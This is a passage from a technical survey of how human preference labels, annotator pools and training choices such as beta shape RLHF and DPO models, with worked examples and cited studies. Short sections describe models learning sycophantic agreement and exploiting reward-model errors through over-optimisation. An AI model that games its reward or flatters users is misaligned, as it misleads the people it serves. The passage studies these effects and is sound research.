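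When a contractor copies a label from a chatbot, the developer pays the human rate for an AI judge's label. The label carries the biases described earlier, such as a preference for longer answers, but it is marked as human, so the developer trusts it. This does the most harm where developers use human labels to correct AI ones, as in Xia and colleagues' method. If a fifth of the "human" labels come from the AI judge being corrected, the gap between human and AI labels on those pairs is zero, so the developer measures only 80% of the true gap and leaves a fifth of the judge's bias in place.

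Careless and hostile raters can weaken the training signal without reversing it. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose at random or picked the worst answer on purpose. Suppose 73% of honest annotators prefer answer B, which is a score gap of about 1 under the Bradley-Terry model. If a tenth of the labels are random, B's share drops to 70.7% and the gap to 0.88. If a tenth of annotators instead pick the answer they like less, B's share drops to 68.4% and the gap to 0.77. Most labels still favor B in both cases. Chatbot labels can be worse because they tend to share a bias, which may be enough to reverse a close result.

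Catching contractors who use AI is difficult. According to Cox, the contractors who check other people's work are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which the instructions call unreliable. They look for repeated words, chatbot-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Word choice is becoming a weaker clue. An honest contractor who reads ChatGPT's answers all day may well start to write like ChatGPT. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model’s Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied 737,083 hours of podcast conversation and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common in unscripted speech after its release. In their experiment with 496 people, a brief chat with a chatbot led participants to adopt its words.

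These clues also come only from the written critique, so they can't reveal when a contractor asks a chatbot which answer is better, copies its choice and then writes the critique unaided. Measuring agreement doesn't help much either, since contractors who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree.

### How the task gets into the label

Annotators fill gaps in written instructions with their own interpretations. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule against "offensive language" that leaves open whether an answer may quote such language to teach about it. Annotators can also misread the task. Many safety datasets show a user's request and a model's answer but ask for a single label. Some annotators then mark a polite refusal as unsafe because the request was vile, even when the instructions tell them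 to judge only the answer.

Annotators who misread the task need training, and ambiguous rules need rewriting, but neither remedy settles a real difference in values. A developer could ask annotators for their reasons to tell these three causes of disagreement apart, but that costs money, and people often explain their own decisions badly. Oesterling and colleagues infer each annotator's rules from the labels. They tag every text with the safety-related concepts it contains, from a list of 483, and fit a small model for each annotator that predicts their labels from the tags. The model labels a text safe unless the concepts in it give evidence of harm. Comparing two annotators' models can then show, for instance, that one annotator objects to any mention of weapons, while the other objects only to answers that comply with a dangerous request.

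Oesterling and colleagues used small models that predicted AI annotators' labels with over 80% accuracy. When they applied the models to DICES, a dataset of human safety ratings, they found misread instructions, unclear rules and differences in priorities between demographic groups. They accept that unclear rules are hard to separate from differences in priorities, since clarifying a rule often means favouring some priorities over others.

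The rating scale limits how much of a judgement the developer can record. If one annotator scores two answers 81 and 79 out of 100 and another scores them 95 and 5, both produce the same preference pair once the developer converts the scores into a choice. Choices and scores can also conflict. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 finding that people sometimes choose one option over another but give the second a higher number. They also cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option changed the results dramatically. An interface that makes annotators pick a winner doesn't record which of them would have chosen "I don't know". A later section covers experiments on whether the choice of scale changes the trained model.

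Under time pressure, annotators tend to judge what they can see quickly. They can tell within seconds that B is the warmer headache answer, but noticing that it ignores the daily ibuprofen requires rereading the prompt and knowing, or finding out, that painkillers can cause headaches. An annotator with forty seconds will mostly judge warmth, while one with five minutes may judge the medical advice, and both will believe they are judging quality.

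The order in which answers appear also affects annotators' choices. Suppose appearing first adds 0.4 to an answer's score. Annotators would then choose the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If the developer always shows the new model's answer first, the new model will look better than it is. Shuffling the order turns this bias into noise, and showing some pairs twice, once in each order, lets the developer measure the effect.

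Length, confidence and formatting are part of the answers themselves, so shuffling doesn't remove their influence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write more and less assertive answers, asked crowdworkers to mark the errors, and compared the results with their own more careful checks. The crowdworkers were less likely to spot factual errors in assertive answers. The study also found that overall preference scores underweighted factuality, and it found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

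The models in that study are out of date, but the difficulty lies with the readers. Newer models make fewer mistakes and word them better, so a hurried annotator is probably less likely to notice one. In 2024 Chatbot Arena added length and formatting to the statistical model behind its ranking, to separate their effects from the rest of an answer's appeal. Length had by far the largest effect, and several models changed places. Project Lily's rules against emojis and AI-speak cover cues that any contractor can recognise. A confident tone is harder to address with rules, because it is a fault only when the answer is wrong, and the annotator has to know that.

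### Choosing only from the answers on offer

In the headache example, the annotator might have wanted a third answer that was warm and also mentioned the painkillers, but had only two to choose from. The annotator chose B for its warmth, and the stored pair counts slightly against mentioning painkillers, even though the annotator never objected to that.

Answers that are too similar cause a related problem. Under the Bradley-Terry model, anything the two answers share cancels out. If both begin with reassurance, the label contains no information about whether the annotator wanted reassurance first.

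*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the study behind the Community Alignment dataset, compared the answers of 21 language models with the preferences of about 15,000 people in five countries. The people's preferences varied significantly more than the models' answers. Collecting answers from several companies' models didn't provide enough variety either. The models answered so much alike that comparisons between their answers were not enough to learn people's preferences on two of the main dimensions along which values differ around the world.

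This can waste a lot of labelling effort. Suppose a model puts reassurance first in 95% of its answers and warnings first in the other 5%. If the developer samples two answers at random, their order will differ only 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). Of 30,000 labels, about 2,850 can show which order people prefer. On the rest, an annotator who strongly wants warnings first has to decide on some other basis, perhaps length. The developer could recruit as widely as PRISM did and still see little disagreement about the order, because so few pairs offer a choice between the two.

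The study's remedy is negatively correlated sampling, which generates the answers together so that each tends to differ from the others. Community Alignment, the dataset built with this method, includes prompts in French, Italian, Hindi and Portuguese. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how opinion divides on a prompt as well as which side won. A drawback of the method is that the model would rarely give some of these answers by itself. But the reward model can't learn a preference that annotators never get a chance to express.

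### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that annotators always have a preference for the task to distort, and they sort labels into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view and responds because the task requires it. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the task, such as an annotator not reading the answer. The fourth kind is a genuine preference, which may still be weak.

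One way to tell genuine preferences from other responses is to ask the same person again. In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone gave the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points. One participant scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could call either balanced or evasive. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

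These proportions cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't measure how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset. The researchers also assigned the classes by hand, partly based on the prompt's topic, so it is unsurprising that all 18 conflicts over greetings and other generic remarks were classed as non-attitudes. Some of these conflicts also have a more ordinary explanation, which is that PRISM participants often scored several models' answers side by side, and the same greeting might deserve 100 next to a dull reply and 50 next to a charming one.

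Ghafouri and colleagues report that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of the similar pairs they rated. This figure needs caution because the researchers matched pairs by the similarity of the prompts, and different answers can deserve different scores even from a perfectly consistent annotator. Only 65 of the 136 conflicting pairs they examined more closely had identical answers.

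Their second test uses PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers picked three pairs of prompts that they judged to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of these comparisons, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to much the same request with the shutdown mechanisms suppressed.

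This instability can shift the average rating a lot or hardly at all. On a pair of questions about reverse-engineering an app for security research, 22% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the two averages were 48 and 49. The individual swings cancelled out, so hiring more annotators would solve most of the problem. On the reactor pair, the averages were 80 and 65. The wording shifted the group's ratings as a whole, so hiring more annotators would make the averages more precise without removing that shift.

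Neither test detects annotators who each interpret "helpful" consistently but differently from one another. To address this, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understand the terms, and replacing broad words with narrower ones such as "accurate", "complete" and "clearly written".

### Does filtering remove noise or a kind of person?

If some labels carry no preference, it seems sensible to remove the annotators who produce them. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing this flipped 18.6% of harm verdicts in PluriHarms and shifted mean ratings by about 13 points.

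Filtering out inconsistent annotators appears to have a smaller effect than the headline figures. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points. The flips come from simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the consistent half reversed 17 verdicts and panels from the inconsistent half reversed 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% appears to add the two counts together, and filtering alone would flip about 11%. Dropping a random half of the annotators would be a useful control, because it might also cause some of those flips.

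Who gets removed depends on how the researchers measured inconsistency, and here they did not ask people the same question twice. They grouped the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied in general:

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}^{\mathrm{rand}}_{a}(t)\right]}$$

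The numerator is the variance of annotator $a$'s ratings across the prompts in theme $t$, which must contain at least five prompts. The denominator is the average variance within random sets of the same number of that annotator's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means that the annotator rates prompts on the same theme similarly, while a ratio near 1 means that their ratings vary about as much within the theme as they do across random prompts.

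This measure can count careful distinctions as inconsistency. One annotator might rate every self-harm prompt about 90, while another gives 10 to a question about which household items to lock away and 95 to a request for a method. The second annotator would have the higher ratio, yet might give exactly the same ratings next week. In their own wording test, the researchers expect annotators to rate a self-harm question as less harmful when it states a protective purpose. An annotator who does so increases their variance within the theme.

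Annotators with higher ratios also judged prompts to be less harmful on average (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that unstable judgements make verdicts more permissive. It may also mean that people who judge case by case find fewer prompts harmful than people who react to the topic. Both are probably partly true, and the ratio doesn't show how much each contributes. Either way, filtering would make the dataset stricter. The two security-research questions average 48 and 49, just under the cutoff of 50 for "harmful", so even a small shift could teach an assistant to refuse them.

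Age, gender, ethnicity, politics and education explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency among the 97 annotators in the analysis. The filter therefore doesn't seem to target a demographic group, and a developer who compared the demographics before and after filtering would probably notice no difference. But the filter can still remove a point of view held across all the groups. The theme explained more than four times as much of the variation in the ratio as the individual annotator did, which is a reason to rewrite or drop troublesome questions before dropping people.

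Repeating actual items is a fairer test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each annotator 15 to 20 earlier items again, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. With 20 repeats and a pass mark of 16 matches, someone who clicks at random between two answers has only about a 0.6% chance of passing. Twenty repeats are too few to rank careful annotators, though. Someone who would match their earlier choice 80% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 13 to 19, so the same pass mark would reject many such people by bad luck.

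A perfect score shows only that an annotator applies the same rule each time. Someone who always picks the longer answer will pass, and so may someone who asks the same chatbot every time. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that it is an open question whether filtering or reweighting labels this way produces a better reward model. Until someone tests that, a developer who filters should keep the removed labels and compare them with the rest. If the people removed often fail to notice that an answer plainly omits a warning sign, the filter has mostly removed noise. If they notice such omissions as well as everyone else and differ only on what counts as harmful, the filter has removed people who disagree.

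## How labels become model behaviour

If 80% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the trained model could give A 80% of the time, nearly always, or at some rate in between. The rate depends on the labels, beta and the reference model, which combine in a short formula.

### The solution that RLHF and DPO share

For one prompt $x$, RLHF looks for the answer probabilities $\pi(y\mid x)$ that give the highest average reward after the penalty for drift. As a sum over all possible answers, the quantity to maximise is

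$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Rafailov and colleagues solve this by introducing the distribution

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the definition gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Putting this into the objective leaves

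$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\right]$$

Training can't change $Z(x)$, which depends only on the rewards, the reference model and beta. The divergence is zero when $\pi$ and $\pi^{*}$ are identical and positive otherwise, so $\pi^{*}$ is the optimal policy.

DPO uses the same relation in reverse, computing rewards from the language model's probabilities and fitting those rewards to the labels. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum even when annotators' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. This matters for a mixed pool of annotators, because their combined choices often don't fit that model.

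With only two answers to compare, $Z(x)$ cancels. If a share $p$ of the labels favour A, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the formula becomes

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(A\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(B\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When the reference model gives two answers equally often, the trained model's odds are the annotators' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. If 80% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, their odds are 4 to 1. At a beta of 1, the model keeps those odds and gives A 80% of the time. At 0.5, the odds become 16 to 1, and the model gives A about 94% of the time. At 0.1, they become 4 to the tenth power, or about a million to one, and the model gives A more than 99.99% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for summarisation and 0.1 by default in their other experiments, so 0.1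 is not an extreme choice.

Training exaggerates the majority's preference because the objective is a high average reward. A model gets a higher average reward by always giving the answer that scores slightly better than by giving it most of the time, and only the penalty for drifting from the original model limits this effect.

### The same people in different proportions

Suppose the annotators come from two groups. Group 1 chooses the headache answer with the warning signs, A, 90% of the time, and group 2 chooses it 20% of the time. Nobody changes their mind, and the reference model gives A and B equally often. The developer changes only how many annotators come from each group:

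| Annotator pool | Labels favouring A | Model gives A at beta 1 | At beta 0.5 | At beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-tenths group 1 | 83% | 83% | 96% | Over 99.99% |
| Half and half | 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| Nine-tenths group 2 | 27% | 27% | 12% | 0.005% |

At a beta of 0.1, training on the first pool's labels produces an assistant that almost always lists the warning signs, while training on the last pool's labels produces one that lists them in about one in 21,000 answers. Even with the balanced pool, training turns a 55% majority preference into a behaviour that appears in 88% of answers.

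The model is most sensitive to recruitment when the annotator pool is close to evenly split. At a beta of 0.1, the model gives A about 20% of the time if 38 of every 100 annotators come from group 1, and about 81% of the time if 48 do. Switching vendors could easily cause a shift of that size, and neither pool would look lopsided.

### Why real training stops short

These figures describe an optimum that real training doesn't reach. The derivation assumes enough labels to measure the pool's preferences exactly, a model that can set its probabilities for each prompt independently, and training that continues until no improvement is possible. In practice, a model uses the same parameters for all prompts, developers stop early, and PPO learns only from answers the model writes. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta, so a beta of 0.1 may have different effects in two RLHF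 systems that scale rewards differently.

The reference model rarely gives two particular answers equally often, although the worked examples assume it does. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, sampled pairs of answers from two small models and found that one answer was usually far more probable than the other. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since each extra word lowers a text's probability. The worked examples therefore apply better to two kinds of answers, such as all those that list warning signs and all those that don't, when rewards are roughly equal within each kind.

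Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) show this exaggeration in actual training. In *BA-DPO*, they added signatures with gender- and race-coded first names to answers and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour certain names. An annotator with the average bias would choose the favoured kind of name about 73% of the time between otherwise equal answers. DPO raised the model's use of the favoured kind from 50% to 96%, well above the annotators' rate but short of the near-certainty that the formula gives at a small beta.

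Ferrara and colleagues also prove that the labels alone can't establish whether such a preference is a bias. If every annotator favours a feature by the same amount, their choices look exactly as they would if the feature made answers better. Comparing annotators shows which of them favour the feature more than others, but measuring the preference they all share requires an outside judgement of what the feature is worth.

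### What one score per answer leaves out

A reward model can match the pool's choice rate exactly when there are only two answers, but with three or more, a divided pool may produce choice rates that no set of scores can match. The fitted scores are then a compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that these scores rank answers by Borda count, a measure from voting theory equal to the average rate at which an answer wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, a fully flexible reward model and equally frequent comparisons of every pair.

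The Borda count can overturn a majority. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer headache answer A, which includes the warnings, to the soothing answer B, and the other 40 prefer B. If the developer compares only these two, A wins, and at a beta of 0.1 the model gives it about 98% of the time. The developer then adds answer C, a rambling version of B that everyone ranks below B. The 60 rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A.

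Response A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, so it averages 60%. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A but always beats C, so it averages 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest. If the reference model gives all three equally often, the trained model gives B about 95% of the time. Without C, the trained model would almost always give A. Adding C, a worse copy of B, makes it almost always give B, although no annotator changed their opinion of A or B.

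The 60 annotators could make A win by lying. If they claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A on top with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this known weakness of the Borda count gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. The incentive is probably weak for contractors, who have little stake in the result and rarely know what others choose. It could be stronger for organised users who send feedback to a public chatbot.

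Comparisons also don't record how strongly each person prefers one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students with college admissions, trained on feedback from mostly well-off customers. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point of satisfaction from reading an irrelevant paragraph about it, and the other 20% gain 20 points because they learn how to afford college, mentioning the grant raises average satisfaction by 3.2 points. Yet 80% of the labels would favour leaving it out, and a model trained on them with a small beta would almost never mention it.

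The problem is less severe when people disagree about every answer to a similar degree. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model ranks answers by average satisfaction if individual departures from the average follow the same well-behaved distribution for each answer. The Pell Grant paragraph doesn't meet this condition because it divides readers much more than an ordinary paragraph does. In such cases, no method that uses only pooled comparisons can always recover the average. Giving less weight to strong feelings also helps prevent a few extreme annotators from controlling the system.

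Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, where a wide range is a sign of hidden disagreement. They tested it on Anthropic's early dataset, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgement preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to trick a model into misbehaving. A version that scored answers near the bottom of their predicted range preferred the harmful answer for 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

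The improvement came from the cautious scoring, because the same model did worse than the ordinary one (32%) when it used average scores. Cautious scoring is better at avoiding harm than at serving minority needs. It would also give a low score to a paragraph that most students find slightly annoying but a few badly need, because it judges the paragraph by the low end of its range of scores.

### How much average satisfaction can suffer

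Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this loss of information can reduce users' satisfaction. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any permitted model could achieve to the average the trained model achieves. A distortion of 5 means the method can leave users with a fifth of the average satisfaction they could have had.

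Their analysis gives each user a satisfaction $u$ between 0 and 1 for every answer, and lets each user choose by a personal Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{user chooses } A \text{ over } B)=\sigma\big(k\,[u(A)-u(B)]\big)$$

The number $k$ sets how sharply choices follow satisfaction. (It is the paper's beta, which is unrelated to the drift penalty.) The logistic function flattens for large differences, so someone who cares ten times as much as someone else doesn't vote ten times as decisively.

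Suppose $k=10$ and about 32% of users get a satisfaction of 1 from answer A, perhaps because painkillers are causing their headaches, and 0 from every other answer. The other 68% get 0 from A and 0.1 from every other answer. Users in the first group almost always choose A, and those in the second choose against it about 73% of the time. The votes in every comparison therefore split 50–50, even though A gives an average satisfaction of 0.32 and each of the other answers gives only 0.07.

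If each user supplies one comparison, no algorithm can identify A from these data, however many users take part. In general, the unavoidable distortion is about half of $k$. Someone who always chooses A but is indifferent among the rest leaves a recognisable pattern across several comparisons. Standard RLHF discards this pattern, but a developer who collects several comparisons from each person and records who made them could in principle use it to do better.

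RLHF and DPO can also do worse than the unavoidable minimum. Without a drift limit, their distortion can reach about $k$ when $k$ is large, and it never exceeds the order of $k^2$. With a drift limit, it can grow exponentially when the answers in the comparisons differ from those the reference model tends to write. For example, if most labels compare A or B with a popular answer C, and few compare A with B directly, the reward model scores A and B mainly by how well they do against C. If a tiny minority loves B, B may win slightly more of those comparisons, even though A would satisfy far more people. If the reference model almost never writes C and the drift limit keeps C rare, training then favours B over A because B has the higher score.

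Developers can easily end up with such a mismatch. Shen, Sharma and Qin note in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that researchers often train reward models on the same few public preference datasets, whose answers may come from quite different models. Rafailov and colleagues train their substitute reference model on the chosen answers partly to reduce this mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the two distributions match.

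They recommend an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't score answers individually. It looks for a model whose answers win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other model within the drift limit. Its distortion stays at the unavoidable minimum of about $k/2$, whichever pairs the annotators compared. It can't recover information missing from the comparisons, so in the example with $k=10$ it would do no better than a guess.

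All of these are worst cases, so they are a poor guide to how much a typical dataset loses. They also depend on treating one person's satisfaction of 0.5 as worth the same as another's, which many philosophers and economists would dispute. The same analysis applies to Chatbot Arena, which fits one score per model to votes from people with very different tasks. Gölz and colleagues warn that showing new and highly ranked models more often, as Chatbot Arena does, could distort the ranking further.

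### How minority preferences disappear

A developer may care about more than average satisfaction. For example, a restaurant assistant might reasonably suggest vegan dishes some of the time even if most annotators prefer meat. Xiao and colleagues examine whether RLHF preserves the proportions of annotators' preferences. They call it preference collapse when a minority's preference almost vanishes from the model's answers.

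Without a drift penalty, if 51% of annotators prefer one answer and 49% the other, the first earns a slightly higher reward, and a model that maximises reward gives it every time. A penalty prevents this, but it also makes the result depend on how often the reference model gives each answer. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A, beta is 1, and the reference model gives A 10% of the time. Multiplying the annotators' odds of 4 to 1 by the reference model's odds of 1 to 9 gives odds of 4 to 9, so the trained model gives A only 31% of the time, even though the reward model is perfectly accurate. If the reference model never gives A, the trained model never will either, however high the reward.

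Minority preferences can therefore lose out whether beta is small or large. The majority in the annotator pool overrides them when beta is small, and their influence depends on how the reference model already behaved when beta is large. Stopping training early makes the result less extreme but doesn't change the solution that training is approaching.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the drift penalty with a bonus for answers the model rarely gives. The model then maximises the average of $r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)$, and at the optimum each answer's probability is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. The model's odds between two answers then equal the annotators' odds, so an 80% majority stays at 80%. The bonus would also encourage nonsense if it applied to every possible string of words, so the practical version matches proportions only among answers to which the reference model gives a reasonably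 high probability.

They tested it on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and the smaller OPT-1.3B. The measured mismatch between the preferences of the trained model and those of the reward model fell by 29% and 41%. But on Llama-2-7B, answers more than doubled in average length and became somewhat less fluent by a standard measure. A measure of variety also fell, although the method is meant to preserve variety. The experiment also compared the trained model with a reward model, rather than with users. If the reward model were fitted to a narrow pool of annotators, a model that matched it faithfully would still misrepresent users.

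Matching proportions is a sensible aim for questions of taste but a poor one for questions of fact. If 27% of annotators don't notice that the headache answer leaves out warning signs, an assistant still should not leave them out for 27% of patients. A developer has to decide whether each prompt concerns taste or fact before choosing a method, and the labels don't record which it is.

### When one label counts as certainty

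The calculations so far use the share of annotators who prefer each answer, but many datasets have only one label per pair. Suppose 80% of all possible annotators would choose A, and the developer asks one of them, who does. In the data, A then wins 100% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a choice is certain only if the reward gap is infinite, and an infinite gap divided by beta is still infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that DPO will push the rejected answer's probability towards zero however large beta is, which means the drift penalty stops working for pairs with a single label.

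The researchers tested this on small artificial problems. With three answers and one label for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking, DPO converged on the top answer at every setting of the penalty. DPO also eliminates answers that never happened to win a comparison. The researchers expect this related problem to be much more common in real data, where a small dataset often has to cover a very large number of possible answers.

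RLHF is less exposed than DPO because developers regularise its reward model, which therefore usually fits the labels imperfectly. The model assigns finite scores, which the drift penalty can counteract. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this accidental protection by dropping the reward model.

Their remedy is identity preference optimization (IPO), which gives training a finite target. Using the ratio $g_\theta$ from the DPO loss, it minimises

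$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log g_\theta(x_i,y_i^{+})-\log g_\theta(x_i,y_i^{-})-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) limits how far a label can push the model. Its loss increases once the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model, exceeds $1/(2\beta)$. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability, a single label sets the target for the chosen answer's share of their combined probability at about 62% when $\beta$ is 1 and about 99% when it is 0.1, whereas DPO's target is 100% in both cases.

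IPO also exaggerates majorities less, but the assistant users get would still depend heavily on whom the developer hired. With many labels per pair and a beta of 0.1, IPO would give A 96%, 62% and 9% of the time for the pools in the earlier table, compared with over 99.99%, 88% and 0.005% for the standard optimum.

DPO can treat a single label as certain, but this risk is easy to overstate for large datasets. Each pair may have only one label, but thousands of pairs pose a similar choice. If annotators favour warnings in 800 of 1,000 such pairs, a model that learns the general pattern learns from an 80% majority. It treats single labels as certain only to the extent that it memorises individual pairs. Memorisation is more likely with a large model, a small dataset and many passes over the data. Early stopping helps, and so does collecting several labels for a sample of pairs to measure how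 much annotators disagree.

### Prompts that nobody labelled

Users mostly ask questions that appear in no preference dataset, so a model's behaviour depends on how training generalises. In RLHF, much of this generalisation happens in the reward model. It may learn from headache questions that annotators tend to prefer warm, detailed answers, because warmth and detail are easy to recognise in any answer. During training, the language model then answers new prompts, perhaps about dizziness or chest pain, and the reward model scores these answers, which no annotator has seen. Annotators' preferences about minor complaints can therefore determine how the assistant answers questions about serious ones.

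Even a weak preference among annotators can change a model's behaviour considerably. Suppose warmth adds only 0.1 to an answer's reward, enough to win 52.5% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. At a beta of 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of a warm answer by $e$, about 2.7. If half of the reference model's answers were warm, 73% of the trained model's would be.

The same reasoning applies to features that merely accompany a high reward. For small changes, a feature's frequency shifts by $1/\beta$ times its covariance with the reward (how much the two rise and fall together) across the reference model's answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies this mechanism for agreement with the user. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, agreement increases, to a first approximation, if agreeing answers score higher on average than the rest.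 Agreement may therefore increase even if annotators never consciously reward it, for example because agreeing answers also tend to be friendlier.

Errors in the reward model spread in the same way, and optimisation selects for those that raise the score. Suppose the score is true quality plus error, and that across the model's possible answers the two vary independently, following bell curves of the same width. Answers that score 2 points above average are then, on average, only 1 point better, and the other point is error. Stronger optimisation finds higher-scoring answers, which tend to have more error as well as more quality. If large errors are more common than large gains in quality, the highest scores may be mostly error. In this process, called reward over-optimisation, the score keeps rising while the answers improve more slowly, stop improving or get worse.

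In RLHF, the drift penalty limits this. The developer computes the penalty on the answers the model currently writes, so a strange new kind of answer incurs it as soon as it appears. A large enough mistake in the reward can still outweigh the penalty.

DPO has no separate reward model for the language model to exploit, but in its basic form its loss depends only on the answers in the dataset. Training can lower the probability of both answers in a pair, as long as the rejected one falls further, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody has judged. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves a related result for IPO, that when the dataset leaves out some possible answers, a model can fit the labels perfectly and still drift without limit from the reference model. IPO's finite target therefore controls the gap between labelled answers but not the probabilities of other answers.

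Training on pairs can go badly wrong. Rafailov and colleagues tested a method simpler than DPO. It raised the probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones, but lacked DPO's extra weight on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" over and over. Models trained with DPO did not do this in their tests.

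Xiao and colleagues cite several studies in which RLHF outperformed DPO. One proposed reason is that RLHF learns from the model's current answers, while DPO relies on a fixed set of older ones. Developers can reduce the gap by collecting new labels on current answers, which also exposes errors that a reward model has learned. But if the same narrow pool of annotators supplies the new labels, the reward model will mainly get better at predicting that pool's preferences.

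## Training the same model on different annotators

To find out whether annotators cause a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the annotators while keeping the base model, prompts, answers, training method and number of labels the same. Few experiments do this, partly because suitable data are scarce. Ferrara and colleagues simulated their annotators' biases and knew of no public preference dataset that both identifies its annotators and contains answers with gender- or race-coded markers. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test with real people.

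### One set of answers, six groups of raters

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific to rate answers to gender-related prompts. An uncensored model with 7 billion parameters wrote the answers, sometimes under instructions to respond as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or someone who believes in patriarchy, so the answers ranged from thoughtful to vile. All participants rated items from the same pool of 1,761, each a prompt with one answer, so the groups could not differ in the topics they raised, as PRISM's participants did.

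Each person rated five items for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality. On average 3.1 people rated each item, and their ratings differed about 85% of the time.

The groups rated the same answers somewhat differently. Ali and colleagues report that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. The odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% greater for Black participants than for White participants, and 27% greater for conservatives than for liberals. Differences in odds can seem larger than the differences in the share of people who agree. If half of White participants agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, about 59% of otherwise similar Black participants would.

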